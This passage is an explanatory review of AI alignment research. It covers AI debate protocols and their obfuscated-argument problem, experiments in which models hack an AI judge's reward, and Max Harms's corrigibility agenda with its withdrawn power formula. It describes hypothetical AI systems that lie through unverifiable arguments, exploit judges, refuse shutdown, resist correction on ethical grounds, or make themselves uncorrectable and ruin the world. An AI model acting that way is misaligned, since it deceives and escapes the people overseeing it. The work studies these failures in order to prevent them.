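The counting game fails in a similar way when the debaters have limited computing power. Suppose a large range is divided into 1,024 small blocks. Both debaters know the total for the whole range, but they can count exactly only within a block and have to estimate the totals for ranges of intermediate size. Alice overstates the total by 8. Each time she splits a range, she adjusts her estimates to divide the excess equally between the halves. If her estimates are good, only about 8 of the blocks end up with a false count. Bob knows the total is wrong but can't tell which half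 to challenge, so he chooses at random. He reaches a false count about 8 times in 1,024, or 0.8% of the time.

In both examples, lying is easier than refuting the lie, because the liar needs only plausible claims that nobody can settle, while the honest debater has to search the whole argument for a flaw.

### Why honest arguments look no better

A judge who refused to trust long arguments in which nobody can vouch for every step would also hurt honest debaters, who need long arguments too. An expert often reaches an answer quickly by using concepts or instincts that a layperson lacks, and explaining the answer without them can take many steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) makes a similar point about AI systems. A computation may be short if only an AI system needs to check each step, but far too long to write out if a person has to check each one.

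Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout its training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model could state how well it worked on each half of the training data and let its opponent challenge either figure. But an efficient model will not have kept that information, so neither debater could identify which figure was wrong.

Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of an honest argument for one of the physics questions, and it already had around 30 claims. For the claims at the ends of its branches, the debaters' probabilities were at most as far apart as about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater on these claims, a judge would often have to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect of a judge.

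Faced with such an argument, a liar can copy the honest debater's complaint and say there must be a mistake but it doesn't know where. The judge then sees a long argument, one debater who thinks a flaw is unlikely and another who thinks a flaw is likely. Spot checks hardly help, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one. If there is one flaw in 10,000 steps, checking 20 of them finds it 0.2% of the time. A judge who was 50% sure the argument was sound should be 50.05% sure after finding nothing wrong in those 20 steps. The judge would have to check 5,000 steps for an even chance of finding the flaw.

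Some long arguments avoid the problem because they still hold when a few steps are wrong. If an argument fails only when at least 500 of its 10,000 steps are wrong, checking 20 steps at random has about a 64% chance of finding an error if it does fail. Barnes and Christiano therefore thought judges could still trust arguments that were robust in this way or short enough to search for errors.

They illustrate the symmetry between honest and obfuscated arguments with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long whose factors nobody has found. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says that it does, because a standard test shows that it isn't prime, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The liar picks some number X and argues:

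1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. So it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the first two claims is false. But a debater who could always tell which one to attack could use that ability to find the factors. The liar makes the same reply to the proof about the test, saying that it contains a mistake but that the liar can't identify which step is wrong.

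Barnes and Christiano don't believe this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so if nobody has found a mistake in the proof, it is probably sound, whereas failing to find a factor shows very little. A judge could also learn to reject arguments that rest on problems known to be hard. They worried more about the physics arguments, because nothing about those arguments looked unusual. As far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and the flaws were hard to find without looking at every step.

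A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the liar's argument is of this suspicious kind. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step. But they feared the honest debater would find it hard to defend its reasons, which might amount to a feeling, gained from solving many physics problems, that one approach is messy and another is clean.

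### What Barnes and Christiano conceded

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify anything a model knew, provided a person could follow each step of some argument for it, even if the whole argument was far too long for anyone to work through. They later wrote that this hope had been "overly optimistic", and that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that can be verified with that much computing power.

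They also stated the limit in terms of complexity theory. If the debaters are limited to P, judges can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the program checking the evidence may use randomness and has a small chance of error.

| | Debaters' computing power | Questions a polynomial-time judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 proposal | Unlimited | PSPACE |
| 2019 rules, with cross-examination | Unlimited | NEXP |
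| 2020 concession | Polynomial time | MA |

The first two rows are still theorems, because they concern debaters that can compute anything. Barnes and Christiano gave up hope that real debaters could come close to those results. Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start and quote from each other's. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this would work and was close to how debate would probably run in practice. But it covers only arguments short enough for the debaters to write down, so it goes no further than MA.

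Barnes and Christiano thought debate might still let people verify arguments too large for them to understand unaided, as long as the arguments were small compared with the computation used in training. They also believed that many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments. They called the problem a possible "important quantitative limitation" and said they had no fix.

Barnes acknowledged having only thin evidence that liars can use the strategy in practice, and told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that somebody with practice could probably produce them at will. They had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Barnes thought she might notice something odd about a bad argument in mechanics, but not in quantum physics, where she didn't know what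 a reasonable argument looked like. Even so, she was pessimistic, and said the problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping".

Rohin Shah summarised the update for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research. He was less sure that obfuscated arguments would matter in practice, and thought general techniques for making AI systems robust might deal with them. The theoretical part of the concession doesn't depend on experimental results, because the 2018 proof relies on debaters who can always find the flaw.

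Little of this was new to debate's inventors. Christiano co-wrote both the proposal and the concession, and Irving commented on drafts of the concession. Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with raising, several years earlier, the general problem that perfect play may require more computation than any debater has. The 2018 paper also discussed whether, in a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, one side could slip in a flaw without the other pointing it out. Barnes and Christiano claimed as new only the observation that a liar in an ordinary debate between people can often create this situation in a way that is hard to tell from honest play.

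They thought iterated amplification, another of Christiano's proposals, probably had the same weakness. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. The holiday question might be split into which climates the traveller likes, what flights cost and whether the passport is ready. The system then trains on the combined answers so it can handle harder questions in the next round. Irving and colleagues had come up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and expected the two methods to have similar powers.

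In amplification, an obfuscated argument would be a way of splitting a question into subquestions that include some the AI system can't answer. The final answer may then be wrong, and people can't always tell this from a good split that gives the right answer unless they work through every subquestion.

Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find the flaws, and later debate protocols added assumptions of roughly this kind. Or they could find a reason to trust what a model has learned from its data without making it defend each conclusion in a debate. Christiano had already begun exploring the second idea under the name "learning the prior", in which people, with help from AI systems, would choose the background assumptions from which a model generalises.

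## Debate after the concession: new protocols with added assumptions

Irving then worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind to look for a class of arguments in which an honest debater can always argue successfully. They published two protocols. The first, from 2023, avoids obfuscated arguments by making a debater write out its whole argument. The second, from 2025, again lets debaters skip most of the argument, but an honest debater is guaranteed to win only if small errors in the steps can't change the conclusion much.

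### Writing out the whole argument

The 2018 proof gave both debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, asked what a debate can settle if the honest side has to be efficient. They treat a task as a list of instructions in ordinary language, some of which call for human judgement. The example in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and somebody has to judge which flaws are clear. An AI system can predict what a person would say about each study, but people have little reason to trust the predictions without a check.

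The protocol has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including her prediction of each human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else. If it is right, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

Bob can find any mistake Alice has made by working through the steps himself, and if she has made none, no choice of step will help him. The honest debater therefore needs only slightly more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. The judge answers a fixed number of questions however long the task is, so a review that involves 10,000 judgements might need a person to make only one of them. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits both the honest debater's computation and the judge's work.

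People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second version has Alice state the probability of each answer. If Bob accepts her figure, the debaters use it to draw an answer at random. If he disputes it, the debate stops and the judge samples human answers to check whether her figure was close enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) restates this version and its main condition, which limits how far small errors in the probabilities can shift the final result. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* also formalises the theorem for this case in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

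The basic protocol is close to what a commenter suggested to Barnes and Christiano in 2020, and it has the limit they pointed out then. Alice must be able to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000. The full argument then has a million steps. Alice could instead write out her own 1,000 steps and expand only the one Bob picks, for a total of 2,000. But this brings obfuscated arguments back, because Alice can fill her list with steps that neither debater can check. Doubly-efficient debate therefore doesn't handle obfuscated arguments that are too long to write out in full, which were the ones that had worried Barnes and Christiano.

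In 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considered letting Bob test whether Alice is bluffing. Suppose she claims to know that a huge number has no factors in any of several ranges. Bob multiplies two primes he chose and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If the copy claims to know the answer and gets it wrong, Bob can prove it, because he knows the factors. This requires questions that Bob can answer and that look just like the real ones. The post gives a counterexample, a type of cryptographic puzzle for which it is hard to produce even one solved example. A commenter asked why the copy couldn't say "I don't know". In reply, the team admitted that it didn't know how to make this protocol work, and promised a better one.

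### Betting against the other side's probabilities

In the earlier recursive debates, Bob had to say where the flaw was, which he can't do if the argument is obfuscated. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) removes this requirement. Alice, the prover, splits claims into parts and chooses which part to examine. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each part is to be true.

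1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small payment if her answer matches a random draw made with Bob's probability.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, and can say how they depend on one another. Together they imply a new probability for the claim that Alice has just split.
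4. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob has moved. She then picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
5. After a set number of rounds, the subclaim is simple enough for a human judge to decide, and the verdict takes the place of Bob's new probability.

Alice's average gain in each round is

(weight of the round) × (direction) × (new probability − old probability)

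where the direction is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The weights grow from round to round, and whatever Alice gains Bob loses. In the last round, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the judge, so she can't tailor it to the argument.

An obfuscated argument for a false claim might have 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, with neither debater knowing which. Bob can give the claim a probability of 0 and each step a probability of 99%, and add that exactly one step is false. His probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from splitting the claim into steps. She then has to bet against one of his 99% figures. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false, for an average of 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. Saying it is too high also averages 0.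 Bob no longer needs to find the flaw, and Alice would have to find it to profit from the debate.

Suppose the claim is true and Bob says it is only 20% likely. Alice says this is too low and offers three tests, any two of which would establish the claim. If Bob admits that all three will pass, he implies that the claim is 100% likely, and Alice is rewarded for the gap of 80 percentage points between this and his original 20%. If he sticks to 20%, he has to give at least one test a less than 50% chance of passing. Alice picks that test, the judge sees it pass, and she is rewarded for a gap of more than 50 points in a round that counts for more.

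### Stability

Alice wins with the three tests because Bob can't deny the claim without being badly wrong about one of them. A chain in which every step has to hold gives her much less protection. If it has 100 independent steps and each is 99% certain, the conclusion has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of holding. If each step is 99.9% certain, the chance is about 90%. Bob can therefore reverse the verdict by lowering each probability by less than one percentage point. He does even better if he claims, as he did against the obfuscated argument, that exactly one step is wrong, because this denies the conclusion outright while his probability for each step is off by only one percentage point.

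Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the missing property stability. In the current version of the paper, an argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in each subclaim's probability can shift the claim's probability by at most ρ × ε. For the three tests ρ is 1.5, and for the chain it is 100. Bob can lie about a conclusion while being off by only 1/ρ as much on each subclaim. The weights must therefore grow by a factor of ρ in each round so that Alice can win back what she loses from his lie.

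The first version of the paper set a stricter condition, requiring the error in the claim to be smaller than the largest error in the subclaims. According to a footnote in the July 2026 revision, the main theorem as first posted contained an error, which three new co-authors found and patched.

The first of the corrected theorem's two parts assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is ρ-stable. If she is honest, she can then guarantee an average payoff of 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against any opponent, however powerful. Here *d* is the number of times the debaters split a claim, and the last round has a weight of 1. With three splits, the payoff is about 0.2 for arguments like the three tests and one in 100 million for chains of 100 steps. In principle, honesty still has a positive payoff with the chain, but that payoff would hardly ever affect training.

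The second part covers dishonesty. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her average payoff to

(share of questions she answers correctly) × 1/ρ^(*d*+1) + a small error

If honesty is worth 0.2 and Alice lies on a quarter of the questions, she averages about 0.15. This part of the argument doesn't require her arguments to be stable or her subclaims to be answerable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety. Unstable arguments may make Alice lose when she is honest, but they don't help her when she lies.

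Together the two parts imply that honesty is Alice's best strategy if Bob always adapts to whatever she does. If each of the two conditions on Alice fails for at most 1% of questions, and training gets close enough to this equilibrium, she will answer fewer than 5% of questions wrongly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest training Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that he has time to adapt.

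The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a judge may still pick the wrong side on a particular one. The theorem shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs him with a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the true answers at every step. The proof's bound on Bob's computing power grows at least fourfold with each extra subclaim, or about a millionfold for ten, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

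That last limit is awkward because the first version of the paper obtained stability by accumulating evidence. If three independent pieces of evidence are each 90% reliable, a majority of them is right 97% of the time. But if all three come from the same faulty dataset, they are right or wrong together, so the vote adds nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol doesn't check for independence, and that safety also depends on independence if designers use voting to make arguments stable. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, tries to formalise this gap, though its author says no debate researcher has checked the work.

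### The dispute over the title

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol on the Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In the most prominent reply, Barnes said she was "really impressed by the technical work" but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. She called the paper's title "a bit misleading" and believed the next version would have a different one. Irving replied "I agree with this!" and then discussed the need for experiments. The July 2026 revision still has the old title, although the claim in its abstract is only to "mitigate" the problem under certain assumptions.

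Jacob Pfau, who has written about oversight with Irving, asked Barnes to explain. He suggested that even if she already knew that obfuscated arguments threaten only the usefulness of debate, the paper should still be significant news to most people who follow the subject. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem that way, as one of telling obfuscated arguments from honest ones, and that she didn't think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020.

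She seems to be right, given how many claims the honest physics arguments relied on. In the same thread, she pointed out that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can add up, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Brown-Cohen and Irving don't claim otherwise. In their post, they credit Barnes with discussing the need for stability in 2020 and say they haven't settled whether most questions have stable arguments. They have shown that their protocol keeps a dishonest debater from benefiting from obfuscation, which the 2020 rules could not do, but it doesn't help an honest debater whose only argument is long and sensitive to errors.

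Barnes was also less sure of the 2020 concession than she had been. She thought it "definitely plausible" that her recipe for building obfuscated arguments doesn't work for every claim. The honest debaters in her experiments may also have used poor tactics, and might have done better with independent lines of evidence. But she thought it was easy to find things a model knows but can't defend with a short, stable argument. Her example, which she credited to Christiano, was a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations.

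Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving said the theory assumes two debaters with the same knowledge and similar computing power, such as two copies of one model. If Alice is a stronger model, she may be able to use arguments that Bob can't defend against. A third commenter asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as finding cheerful claims more probable. Irving agreed this was a big issue, because such a bias can spoil the result even if somebody checks every branch of the argument. He was especially concerned about organisations that plan to use these methods to oversee automated safety research, because people "love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

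### A simpler protocol and a proof of its limits

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which Brown-Cohen wrote with Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen, replaced the system of bets in October 2026. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that it would take too few errors to overturn her conclusion, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim for the next round.

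Suppose Alice justifies a statistical assumption by saying that most published papers support it. If she claims that two-thirds of the papers support it when most do not, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of finding a misdescribed paper by picking at random from those she cites. If she claims that only 50 of 99 papers support it, a single error would overturn her conclusion, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to error.

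With three rounds of the first kind, Bob catches a lie in at least 1 debate out of 64, so repeating the debate about 190 times gives him a 95% chance of catching one. Splitting every claim into 99 papers and checking them all would take nearly a million judgements. Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one gives a guarantee for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

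However, it covers exactly the same class of stable problems, and the paper proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can query but knows nothing else about. If the best available argument is a chain in which every step must hold, finding a flaw takes roughly as many queries as checking the whole chain. This proof supports the 2020 concession, but only for black-box protocols. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) cites obfuscated arguments as a limitation of debate and does without the second debater, using proofs that a single AI system can give about tasks that involve human judgement.

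### Experiments with language models

In his reply to Barnes, Irving said that experiments since 2020 had lacked the power to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted to test whether well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate reach the right answer very reliably. She contrasted this with testing only whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin, which requires many cheap, shallow examples.

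Most recent studies are of the kind she had in mind. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge factual claims about it. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while advice from a single AI system lowered it by 1.3%. Language models playing the part of such people were more accurate after a debate than the humans were, at 78.5% against 70.1%.

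Other models gained less as judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.85% to 90.40% when the experimenters gave it no prior beliefs. It lowered the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.26% to 78.95%, though this drop fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that, on subjective questions, the debater who spoke second had a significant advantage. Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, but their arguments for the opposite side were rated better in direct comparisons.

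These experiments test whether debate helps a judge, but they use models that weren't trained to win debates under the protocol being tested. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models to debate and compared the results with RLAIF, a method that uses an AI judge's ratings as the reward. Under RLAIF, accuracy eventually collapsed as the model learned to exploit the judge. Debate prevented the collapse and reached a higher peak accuracy, but it levelled off below the accuracy achieved by training on verified answers. The paper leaves open whether the benefit carries over to questions whose answers nobody can verify, which debate is intended for.

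In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report the first attempt to train language models with the prover-estimator protocol from start to finish. Both debaters began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model. They debated multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long, and two larger models stood in for the human judge. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with the estimator updated after every round and the prover after every fifth. Guan and Hou found that the debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play, and concluded that training doesn't reliably find the honest equilibrium even if one exists.

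Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but results from a model this small are weak evidence for that. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, and the scoring counted these failures as perfect predictions. The experiment also provides little evidence about obfuscation, because Guan and Hou trained the estimator on the judge's verdicts for individual subclaims, and nobody can supply such verdicts for an obfuscated argument.

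A direct test would need questions whose answers honest debaters know but struggle to justify step by step. Pfau suggested asking whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and letting only the debaters see the proof. A liar could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue about which one is more natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

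## Corrigibility as Singular Target: a formula withdrawn and a strategy kept

Debate is meant to help people judge an AI system's work, but it doesn't make the system accept their verdict. Max Harms (2024) returned to that problem in *CAST*, the overview of a series of essays on Corrigibility as Singular Target. Harms works at MIRI but described the agenda as independent research that his colleagues didn't necessarily endorse. The 2015 paper had tried to add shutdown to an agent that already had another goal. Harms proposed making corrigibility the agent's only ultimate goal, and offered a formula for measuring it. He withdrew the formula in November 2025 because an agent that maximised it would ruin the world.

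### Why a near miss might be recoverable

Harms uses "principal" to mean the person or group that an AI system answers to. A corrigible system, as he defines it, regards itself as a tool that may have flaws and tries to keep its principal able to find and fix them. If the principal wants coffee, the system checks that the cup won't burn anyone before bringing it. It reports its own reasoning, points out possible defects in its design and shuts down when told to. It would also build a bioweapon if the principal confirmed the order after repeated warnings, so Harms thought misuse was probably the strategy's greatest flaw. He imagined a principal of perhaps five wise and stable people, chosen by various governments and acting by consensus.

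Harms expected the first attempt at training to miss any target, but he thought developers could correct a near miss more easily if they had aimed for corrigibility. If they aim for human values and get something slightly different, the system will protect the goal it has. Even a system that cares 60% about paperclips and 40% about staples has a reason to keep its interest in staples, in case they turn out to be easier to make. A mostly corrigible system would often let its developers change it, so they could make it more corrigible. Harms compared this process to a marble rolling into a basin with true corrigibility at the bottom. He also thought corrigibility was a much simpler idea than human values, and so an easier target.

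The argument fails if corrigibility has to compete with other ultimate goals. A system trained to be equally corrigible and ethical might learn a faulty version of ethics and then resist correction on ethical grounds. Under CAST, other good behaviour comes from the principal's instructions. The principal can tell the system to be helpful and harmless towards customers, and can change those instructions later.

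Developers would first train the system on examples of corrigible behaviour. They would then move it gradually into unfamiliar tasks, look for lapses, add corrected examples and raise its abilities slowly. Harms gave particular weight to the objection that learning to be competent includes learning to protect oneself from interference, and that a system might apply that lesson to its principal's corrections. He didn't know whether this pressure would be stronger than the basin's pull towards corrigibility.

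### A formula for power

To define corrigibility mathematically, Harms started with power, meaning how much the world responds to a person's choices. His example is Queen Alice, whose servants can bring her pizza (worth 80 to her), cake (worth 10) or broccoli (worth −50). She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5%.

| What the servants do | Score for Alice's order | Baseline | Power |
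|---|---|---|---|
| Bring what she ordered 70% of the time, and each other food 15% | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she ordered | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Ignore her order and bring what her body language shows she likes | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

The servants in the last row always bring Alice her pizza, but she has no power over them because her order makes no difference. To detect this, the formula treats her order as a mistake, keeping the order her values would produce but giving her the body language of someone with random tastes. Servants who read body language then bring a random food, which is worth 13.3 to Alice on average. Harms subtracted the baseline, which is the value she could expect if her order came from random tastes too, so that a score of zero would mean a person is powerless.

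The general formula averages over many possible value systems:

power = E[*v*(world) | values *v*′, action from *v*] − E[*v*(world) | values *v*′, action from *v*′]

It draws two value systems, *v* and *v*′, independently from a fixed list that favours simple ones. In both terms, the person holds *v*′ and the formula scores the resulting world by *v*. In the first term, the person acts as someone with values *v* would, so the term measures how well the world turns out by the values the action expresses. In the second, the person acts on *v*′, so the term measures how well the world turns out by values that had no part in the action. The list has to be fixed because an AI system could otherwise raise the score by making people's values more random.

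Harms then multiplied two quantities to get corrigibility. One is the power that the principal gains from the AI system's policy, compared with a policy of doing nothing. The other is a similarity factor between 0 and 1, meant to discourage brainwashing, which falls if the system changes what the principal is likely to value.

Harms thought this solved a toy version of the shutdown problem better than any other solution he had seen. Even if the system is almost sure that its principal wants it to shut down, it waits for the command, because shutting down early would leave it unable to respond to any other command. It helps the principal express a choice and then obeys. It gains nothing by forcing the principal to order pizza, because a forced order doesn't depend on the principal's values, so the formula's two terms are equal.

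The formula worked less well over many steps. A system that averaged its score over all future moments might refuse to shut down, in case a later version of the principal wanted a working system. Harms suggested giving most of the weight to the present.

### Ruining the world when actions match values

A system powerful enough to reshape the world can change the subtracted term, although the term looks harmless in Alice's case, where it is 13.3 whatever the servants do. Harms explained the consequences in *Serious Flaws in CAST*, published on 19 November 2025, 17 months after the formula.

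Suppose there are two equally likely value systems. Each assigns 1 to its own best world, 0 to the other's best world and −10 to a ruined world. The AI system can bring about any of these worlds, and it knows both the human's real values and the values that the human's action expresses. An obedient policy always creates the best world for the expressed values. A ruinous policy does the same when the expressed values conflict with the real ones, but ruins the world when they agree.

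The formula draws *v* and *v*′ separately, so they are the same half the time. Each entry below is the first term minus the second.

| | Obedient policy | Ruinous policy |
|---|---|---|
| *v* and *v*′ are the same | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| *v* and *v*′ differ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Average | 0.5 | 5.5 |

When the two value systems are the same, both terms describe the same ruined world, so the ruin doesn't lower the score. When they differ, the first term describes a human who acts against their real values and a system that obeys, while the second describes a human who acts on their real values and a system that ruins the world. Subtracting the ruined world's value of −10 then adds 10 to the score. A worse ruin would raise the score further. If the ruined world were worth −100, the ruinous policy would score 50.5.

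Real people mostly do what their values suggest, so the system would ruin the world in almost every real case and obey only in hypothetical ones. Harms expected the system to make itself impossible to correct, then turn as much of the universe as possible into whatever most value systems hate, possibly including torture.

The rest of the corrigibility formula doesn't prevent this. The formula compares the policy with doing nothing, but this subtracts the same amount from both scores. The similarity factor doesn't help in the one-step game either, because the system ruins the world after the human has acted, too late to affect the values behind the action.

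In 2024, Harms had reasoned that the system would consider only the human's action, since the human's real values didn't directly affect the score. He did notice a milder problem with the subtracted term: a system could raise its score by making each value system's best world as bad as possible for the others. He wrote that he wasn't sure how much to worry about this and that it probably needed more thought.

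The problem is serious even in the small example. Suppose each value system rates two versions of its best world equally, but the other value system gives one version 0 and the other −5. An obedient system that always picks the −5 version scores 1 − (1 − 5)/2 = 3, compared with 0.5 for picking the 0 version. It can do this without knowing anything about the human's real values.

### The patches and the minus sign

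The obvious fix is to delete the subtracted term, which in the example gives obedience a score of 1 and the ruinous policy a score of −4.5. But Harms saw that when the human's instructions are unclear, the system would then tend towards whatever typical values favour. If most of those values favoured giving it more power, it might gather power until somebody clarified the instructions.

He also considered keeping the subtraction but drawing a third value system, so that the human's action no longer matches their real values in the second term either. The obedient policy then scores higher than the ruinous one, 0.5 to 0.25, but the formula still rewards spite, and the nastier version of obedience still scores 3. Harms objected that the patch made the formula more complicated, kept the minus sign and didn't cleanly capture what power means. He meant the patch to stop the human's values from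 influencing what the system does, except through the human's action. But he added that designers couldn't assume the system had no other way to tell what the human wants, so they would have to teach it to ignore the human's values.

In a review posted with *CAST*, one reader still expected somebody to find a plausible fix and suggested several possibilities. One was to halve the subtracted term, which the reader thought would save the universe but still let the system gather resources for its user. In Harms's formula, this works with two value systems, where obedience scores 0.75 and the ruinous policy scores 0.5. It fails with 100 equally likely value systems, where obedience scores 0.995 and the ruinous policy scores 5.89, because the subtracted term penalizes the ruin in only 1% of the first term's cases.

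Harms decided to "halt, melt, and catch fire", and kept the formula only as a cautionary tale. He advises extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of human values, which is close to the maxim that the wiki page on utility indifference drew from the 2015 design. That design subtracted the agent's expected utility from shutdown, so the agent was indifferent to whether a shutdown became a disaster. Harms's formula can even reward the disaster. In both cases the subtracted term was meant as a baseline, but the agent could change it.

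The repetition is striking because Harms knew the earlier work well. He listed the 2015 paper among his sources and worked with some of its authors. But he thought their main mistake was trying to assemble corrigibility from parts such as shutdown, which he compared to growing an animal's organs separately and stitching them together. Making corrigibility the only goal avoids that mistake but does not protect against a badly chosen baseline.

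### What the basin picture hides

Harms made two further concessions in November 2025 that matter more to the strategy than the first. He had never wanted developers to rely on the formula. He called it "faux" in the title of the essay that introduced it, and trusted carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour more. But he did rely on developers being able to recover from a near miss.

Jeremy Gillen, another researcher, persuaded him that the basin picture makes this look easier than it is. A system that behaves almost corrigibly appears close to a perfectly corrigible one because distance in the picture represents difference in behaviour. But developers can't adjust behaviour directly. They change the software, where a small edit may greatly change how corrigible the system is, and a small improvement in corrigibility may require an enormous edit.

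In an extreme example from Harms, neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. A system might then be near the bottom of the basin in its behaviour, but to get any further its developers would have to switch to a different architecture and build an almost entirely new mind, which might not land in the basin at all. Developers could avoid such jumps if small adjustments were always enough, but Harms called this a significant extra assumption and said he wasn't confident it was true.

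A commenter thought this was a weak counterargument, because developers who make a large change just need to be careful to land in the basin again, and they may not need large changes if they only want moderately capable systems. Another commenter asked how anybody could tell whether a system was in the basin. That seems the harder problem, because even a system that welcomes correction doesn't improve unless someone, possibly with its help, finds out what to correct.

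Harms's remaining concession was that he now expected developers at this step to stop finding flaws long before they had a system whose corrigibility would survive new situations and new ways of understanding the world. He credited conversations with Gillen and John Wentworth, though he wasn't sure Wentworth agreed with his account.

Harms compared the problem to repairing an engine that makes a grinding noise. A mechanic can replace parts until the noise stops, but the fault may still be there. Each round of testing an AI system could likewise remove the visible signs of a flaw without removing the flaw. The mechanic can normally find out by running the engine, but developers can't safely do that with a very powerful AI system, because the first real failure might be irreversible. A good theory of engines would tell the mechanic what else to check, such as the mix of air and fuel, but there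 is no comparable theory of minds. Without one, Harms saw "very little hope" that developers would know what to look for.

One reviewer replied that this is a criticism of current methods for training and checking AI systems, not of CAST. That is partly right, since any target would face the same difficulty. But CAST's main advantage over other targets is that its flaws are easier to correct, and developers lose much of that advantage if they can't see the flaws.

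### What Harms still defends

Harms wrote that he "still basically" believed CAST was right. He still thought that a near miss might be recoverable if developers aimed for corrigibility, but could be a catastrophe if they aimed for goodness. He still argued that corrigibility is simpler than human values, and that adding other goals could overwhelm it. He now put more weight on theory, and thought that attention to corrigibility might buy time for trial and error if developers also had a rich understanding of how minds work.

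This defends CAST as the best of several bad options. Harms had said from the beginning that it would be wiser to stop building more capable systems until the science caught up. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a debate with Gillen that Doom Debates posted five days before the concession, he said he was not optimistic.

Some readers were more hopeful than he was. One commenter never expected corrigibility to work for extremely capable systems, but thought it could make less capable ones safer and more useful, for instance in biotechnology research to increase human intelligence. A reviewer still considered CAST underrated, mainly because it explains why mixing corrigibility with other goals is dangerous. The reviewer's remaining doubts were about concentration of power, since a corrigible system serves whoever controls it.

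### How the flaw went unnoticed

Harms found the flaw himself while working through a toy problem at the request of a researcher who posts as Towards_Keeperhood. He said in his own defence that nobody else who read the work seemed to have noticed it. But he admitted that few people had examined the mathematics and that, as far as he knew, no other MIRI researcher had checked it seriously.

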